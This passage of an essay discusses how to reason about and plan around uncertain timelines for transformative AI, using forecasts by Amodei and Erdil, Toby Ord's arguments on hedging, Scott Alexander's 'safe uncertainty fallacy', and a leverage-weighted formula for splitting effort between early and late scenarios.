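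If Amodei meant 95%, he left only a 5% chance for all other outcomes, including a long delay, a failure of present methods, and AI of this kind never arriving. He also committed himself to lowering his 95% estimate if the early dates pass and he has no new evidence. Suppose he gave a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. If AI of this kind has not arrived by then, his estimate for arrival by the end of 2030 should fall to 90%, because 45 of the remaining 50 percentage points were assigned to the years 2028 to 2030. He would need new evidence to keep saying 95%.

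One advantage of a narrow forecast is that people can check it soon. The lognormal curve that fits Erdil's forecast gives about a 17% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, if we again ignore the differences between the two events. Arrival by then would favor Amodei's forecast over Erdil's by a factor of about 6, while no arrival would favor Erdil's by a factor of about 17. Amodei has more to lose from a miss than to gain from a hit, as forecasters who are nearly certain usually do.

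### Two misuses of a wide interval

A wide interval creates different problems, particularly in government. Ord worries that a minister who hears that experts find many dates credible will choose the most convenient one. He compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because experts find that credible too.

The interval in the specimen forecast includes both 2030 and 2050, but the forecaster gives a 25% chance of arrival by October 2030 and an 80% chance by October 2050. A minister who plans on having until 2050 will probably have less time than that, even though the date is within the interval. In an interview, Ord gave the example of a town near a volcano, which needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year and earthworks in case it takes ten. The minister likewise needs to prepare for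 both early and late arrival.

The second misuse is to treat "we don't know" as a reason to wait. Ord argues that the uncertainty probably won't go away until transformative AI is almost here, when it will be too late for all but the bluntest responses. If a preparation takes five years, the chance in the running example that AI arrives before the preparation is finished is 33% if work starts now and 58% if it starts in five years. Waiting may not narrow the interval, which in the running example is slightly wider after five uneventful years. Waiting is worthwhile only if people expect to learn something that would change what they do, and can still act in time.

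Alexander described a similar mistake in 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The "safe uncertainty fallacy" is the argument that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. Alexander wrote that people had used it for years to dismiss early AI timelines. He was criticizing Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that going ahead with fire was still good on balance, and that society should "take the plunge" with AI.

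Alexander looked for a version of Cowen's argument that worked, and rejected three. The first is that inventions have almost never threatened to wipe out humanity, so people should consider the risk very low unless they have strong evidence otherwise. Alexander replied that someone could just as easily count the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which gives a rate near 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so it deserves a probability of about 1%. But the number of outcomes depends on how finely people divide them. The third treats anything unproven as impossible. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, Alexander wrote, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence the virus could spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

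These replies also apply to anyone who is confident that AI is far away because the date is unknown. But Alexander's own rule for ignorance, that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, doesn't work for dates. A forecaster who gave 50% to both "AI arrives by 2030" and "AI arrives by 2060" would be assigning no probability to arrival between those years, so forecasters still need a starting distribution over dates.

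### Planning for early and late dates

People who take the whole interval seriously can still disagree about how to act on it. Ord wants people working on AI to prepare collectively for both early and late arrival. He recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more against early arrival, because the world will be least prepared then. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organization or training students.

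Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving before then at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. In the running example it would keep 67%, and a ten-year project would keep 42%. The five-year project is then better than an immediate alternative if it would do at least 1.5 times as much good, and the ten-year project if it would do at least 2.4 times as much. Ord considers such differences common. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and which more than 10,000 people have since joined. This is a single success chosen by one of its founders, and most new organizations do less well.

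Late arrival also changes which plans make sense. By 2035 there will be a different American president, and there may be different leading AI companies and a Chinese chip industry that no longer depends on imports. Ord therefore recommends relying less on plans that fit only today's conditions.

Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher whose comment was mentioned earlier, thinks most people should focus on early dates because work on them has more *leverage*, meaning that the same effort does more good if the scenario happens. In his view, this is because fewer people are working on such scenarios, the world will have changed less, and the risks are greater. He also thinks work aimed at early dates would be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late dates would be if AI came early.

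Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of a scenario from the leverage of work on it. It accepts that neglect and a higher risk of AI takeover are important reasons to work on early scenarios, but argues that there are also major considerations on the other side.

A simple calculation shows how two people can accept the same interval and make different plans. Suppose that work on early scenarios pays off only if AI arrives within five years, that work on late ones pays off only if it arrives later, and that each doubling of effort on either adds the same benefit. If p is the chance of arrival within five years and L is how many times more leverage early work has, the best share of effort for early scenarios is

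pL / (pL + 1 − p)

| Chance of arrival within five years | Equal leverage | Early work has 2 times the leverage | Early work has 5 times the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 20% | 33% | 56% |
| 33% (running example) | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% (Greenblatt, for fully automated AI research) | 50% | 67% | 83% |

Two people can accept the running example's interval and still plan differently. Someone who sees no difference in leverage would put a third of all effort into early scenarios, while someone who thinks early work has five times the leverage would put in 71%. Greenblatt concludes that most people should focus on early dates. This requires early work to have more than twice the leverage if the chance of early AI is 33%, and more than four times if it is 20%. The requirement is lower if he is right that early work stays useful when AI is late.

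What each person should do also depends on what others are already doing. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival, though he isn't sure because it is hard to know the full range of their work. If 80% of their effort already goes to early scenarios, the next person in the running example should work on a late one, even if early work has five times the leverage.
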